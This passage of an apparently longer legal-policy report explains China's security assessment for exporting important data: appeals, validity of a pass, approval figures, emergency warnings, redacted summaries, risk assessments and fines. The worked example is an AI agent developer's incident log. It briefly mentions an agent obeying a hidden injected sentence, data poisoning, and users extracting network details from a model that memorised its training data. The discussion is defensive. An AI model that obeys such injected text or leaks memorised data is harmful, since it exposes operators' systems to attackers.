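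If the CAC refuses, the developer has 15 working days from receiving the result to ask it to reconsider. The CAC re-examines the case itself, and its second decision is final under the measures. The measures set no time limit for that decision, so day 72 is only the last day for making the request.

### How long a pass lasts

A pass was originally valid for two years. In Article 9 of the 2024 Provisions, the Cyberspace Administration of China extended this to three years from the date of the result. Near the end of that period, a company can ask for another three years if nothing has happened that requires a new assessment.

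Under the 2022 measures, the developer must apply again if the purpose, method, scope or type of data changes in a way that affects the data's security, or if the university wants to keep important data for longer than agreed. If the approval covered only analysis of the grid log, training a model on it would probably require a new application. A change in control of the university, in the contract or in the law of the university's country could also require one if it affected the data's security.

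Without an extension, a pass lasts at most three years, and the CAC can end it sooner by ordering the company to stop an export that no longer meets the requirements. The company must then fix the problem and apply again.

### What the approval figures show

MLex's *China completes 298 data-export security assessments by March, regulator says* (2025) gives the same figures as the CAC answers that SESEC translated. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data. It refused seven of those 44 (15.9%). The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC allowed 325 (63.9%) to leave China.

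The gap between the two rates suggests that the CAC often approves part of an application. The average application contained between 11 and 12 items, so seven refused applications of that size would account for about 81 of the 184 items the CAC did not approve. Unless the refused applications were unusually large, the CAC must also have removed many items from applications it otherwise passed. It might let the university receive the agent's commands but not the grid company's network addresses.

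The CAC appears to refuse important data more often than other exports, though the figures cover different periods. Only 44 applications involved important data, so one more refusal would have raised their failure rate by more than two percentage points. Chik reports in *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers* that the CAC blocked fewer than 10% of all exports in 2024. Wang Qi, a deputy director at the CAC, said most failures happened because companies had not obtained consent from the people the data described. A few exports of important data failed because the companies had not shown enough need or because the data posed security risks.

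No newer figures for important data appear to be public. Morrison Foerster's *China’s New CBDT Regime* reports that the CAC celebrated the first anniversary of the 2024 Provisions with an article on its achievements. GMT8 Press' *Implementation of the Regulations on Promoting and Standardizing the Cross-border Flow* (2026) describes the second anniversary and credits the Provisions with narrowing the scope of assessments. A low number of applications may therefore partly reflect the looser rules rather than a lack of interest in exporting data.

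### What the figures leave out

The published figures are not broken down by industry, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 509 items came from an AI company, let alone whether any was a red-team report or an incident log. The figures also come without a definition of "item", which could mean anything from a single database field to a whole category of records.

The count of completed assessments probably also leaves out many failed attempts. The provincial office may have returned some applications as incomplete, and the CAC may have declined to accept others. Some companies may have given up after a discouraging conversation with an official or a lawyer. These attempts may not be counted among the seven refusals.

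Other companies never apply. Yin and colleagues warn that the official lists are so patchy that organisations may export potentially important data without realising they need approval. A company may also remove the sensitive parts of a file, or decide that a foreign project is not worth three months of paperwork. The approval rate does not capture these decisions, though they could affect AI research far more than formal refusals do.

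The 84% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the grid log's chance of passing. The companies that applied may have had unusually strong reasons to export data, such as a factory abroad that could not operate without it. A university that wants to study a past failure has a weaker claim to need the original log, and its researchers may also want to share their evidence widely. But an application for one short log may be easier to review than one for a continuous flow of data from a large business.

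### When a warning cannot wait

Suppose the developer discovers on a Monday that its agent may restart the wrong server when two servers have similar names. A foreign grid operator uses the same agent and needs to know that week. If the warning contained important data and the developer applied for a security assessment the same day, the CAC could take until the twelfth week to reply without missing a deadline.

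The time limits are maximums, so the CAC could decide sooner, but the 2022 measures give an applicant no right to a faster review in an emergency. The measures also contain no emergency exemption for important data, and the exemptions for personal information and for the car industry would not apply. Mok (2026) reports in *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security* that the CAC's answers of July 2026 deal with sending HR information abroad, so they are unlikely to provide for emergencies involving important data.

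Beijing's negative list would not help much in a case this urgent, because confirming that the warning was not on it could take four weeks under the municipal government's filing procedure.

### Could the developer get approval in advance?

The developer might instead apply for approval before an incident happens. The measures refer to export activities, and the assessment covers the purpose, scope and types of data, so an application does not seem to require a finished file. The developer could ask to send a named foreign partner a defined set of incident records for three years. If the CAC approved, the developer could send a record within those limits the day engineers wrote it.

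This would work best for predictable records. For example, the application could cover the time of each failure, the agent's version, the commands that led to the failure and the action staff took, with an annual limit on the number of records. It could exclude network addresses and details of how to attack a system. Reviewers would then have something specific to assess without knowing what the next incident would be.

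Unusual incidents, where a warning often matters most, would be harder to cover in an application. If an agent failed in a way the application had not described, the record might contain a new type of data and need a new assessment. A very broad application would reduce this risk but make it harder for the developer to show that every possible export was necessary.

The developer must also submit a contract with the foreign recipient, so approval to send records to one university would not let it warn 40 grid operators. It could apply in advance for a few important partners, or ask whether one shared contract could cover them all. The measures do not mention this kind of standing approval by name, and there seems to be no published case of the CAC granting it for AI incidents. The developer should discuss the idea with the CAC's provincial office before relying on it.

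### Would a redacted summary be enough?

In an emergency, a summary is usually more useful than either kind of application. The foreign grid operator needs to know that the agent confuses similar names, which versions do this, and that it should stop the agent from restarting servers without human approval. The operator does not need the Chinese company's name, network addresses or original commands. If the summary would not directly endanger a protected interest and no designation covers it, the developer can send it at once without a security assessment.

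Renaming the file from "log" to "summary" does not lower its grade. The developer has to check what a reader could learn from the new text, especially when combined with public information. Removing the grid company's name would achieve little if the summary still showed that the failure happened at a province's only operator. The developer must also check whether the authority's notice covers every record of that incident. If it does, the developer should get an answer from the authority before sending a shortened version.

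Redaction does not work when the warning has to include the dangerous detail. If an agent obeys a hidden sentence, engineers abroad may need the exact wording to block it, but an attacker could use it too. A general instruction to turn the agent off until a patch arrives would be safer to send and might be enough for a few days. The 2021 ban could still stop the developer from sharing the sentence with anyone except the product's provider.

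The recipient of a summary also has to trust the developer, because researchers cannot use a summary to check whether the agent really confused the names or an engineer had given it the wrong instructions. The developer could send the warning within two days and apply separately to export the log for research. The application would need to explain what the log would add, because reviewers may otherwise ask why the summary is not enough.

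### Duties that continue after approval

Data is still classed as important after it passes the assessment. The developer still has to protect the grid log in China, even if it only keeps a copy in an archive, because the Data Security Law counts storage as data processing. Article 31 of the 2025 regulations also requires the developer to assess the risk before giving important data to another organisation, even one in China, unless it is carrying out a legal duty.

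The Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment, in force since 20 August 2026, set out the yearly assessment in more detail. Allen & Gledhill's *China introduces new requirements for network data security risk assessments* (2026) notes that they turn a general legal duty into a process with fixed deadlines and reporting channels. Geopolitechs describes the main steps for a handler of important data:

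- It assesses its risks every year, and reassesses the affected part if the security of its important data changes materially.
- It does the work itself, with a named person in charge, or hires an outside assessor.
- It submits the report within 20 working days of finishing the assessment and keeps it for at least three years.

Sector regulators pass the reports they receive to the cyberspace authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has confirmed that these authorities also take reports directly from companies with no clear regulator. The CAC shares the reports with the telecoms, police and state security authorities. A developer whose incident log has been designated important data can therefore expect several agencies to see its account of how well it protects the log.

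The assessment covers how the company uses its data and every system that holds a copy. AI developers also have to consider data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model, and memorisation, in which a model repeats its training data. If the Beijing developer trained a new agent on the grid log, it would have to consider whether a user could get the agent to reveal the company's network details. If so, a foreign user might obtain important data through the agent even though the developer had never sent the log abroad.

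A software company may also have to follow trial rules that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in 2024 for the sectors it regulates. The rules cover whether the company has suitable procedures, technical protection and responsible staff, and whether its employees understand data security law.

Regulators may order a company to hire a certified assessor if its data processing carries a large risk or if it has a serious breach. In state television's report on the measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the two ministries, law professor Wang Limei warned that some companies might report only good news when they assess themselves. No outside assessor may do more than three yearly assessments in a row for the same client.

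The yearly report cannot replace an export application. Article 52 of the 2025 regulations calls for better coordination between the two, but Geopolitechs notes that officials have not yet set criteria for when one assessment can count towards another. The developer can use the same facts and evidence in both documents, but it should expect to prepare both.

### Penalties

The Ministry of Public Security issued the 2026 measures with the Cyberspace Administration of China and the industry ministry. It says the police will check whether companies' risk reports are accurate. If a company's handling of important data could endanger national security or the public interest, the police will order it to fix the problem. If it refuses or does not do enough, they can make it stop processing the data. An AI developer could then lose access to records it needs to repair its product.

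The Data Security Law sets the main fines, in yuan:

| Breach | Fine for the company | Fine for managers and others directly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting important data unlawfully (Article 46) | 100,000 to 1 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| The same breach in a serious case | 1 million to 10 million | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Failing to carry out data security duties, including the risk assessment (Article 45) | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
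| The same failure if the company refuses to correct it or causes serious harm, such as a large leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |

For less serious breaches under both articles, officials order the company to correct the breach, give it a warning and may fine it. In more serious cases, they can also suspend its business or revoke its licences. Under the 2022 measures, violations that amount to a crime can also lead to prosecution.

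A company that exports data while its application is pending risks a formal investigation. Yin and colleagues write that incomplete filings or signs of "gun jumping", meaning exporting too early, can lead regulators to open one. They are discussing personal information, but add that regulators are also paying more attention to illegal exports of important data. The CAC has promised not to punish companies for failing to identify important data before any rules or notice exist, as Conventus Law also describes. That promise would not protect the developer once an authority had designated its grid log.

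The university could face consequences too. Article 2 of the Data Security Law allows China to pursue people who handle data abroad in ways that harm its national security or public interest. The law firm JunHe says the revised Cybersecurity Law also makes it easier to act against people abroad who endanger China's cybersecurity, and that the authorities can freeze assets if the harm is serious. A professor who received a harmless summary would have little to fear from these provisions, but publishing the grid company's network details would be much riskier, even if the developer had exported them lawfully.
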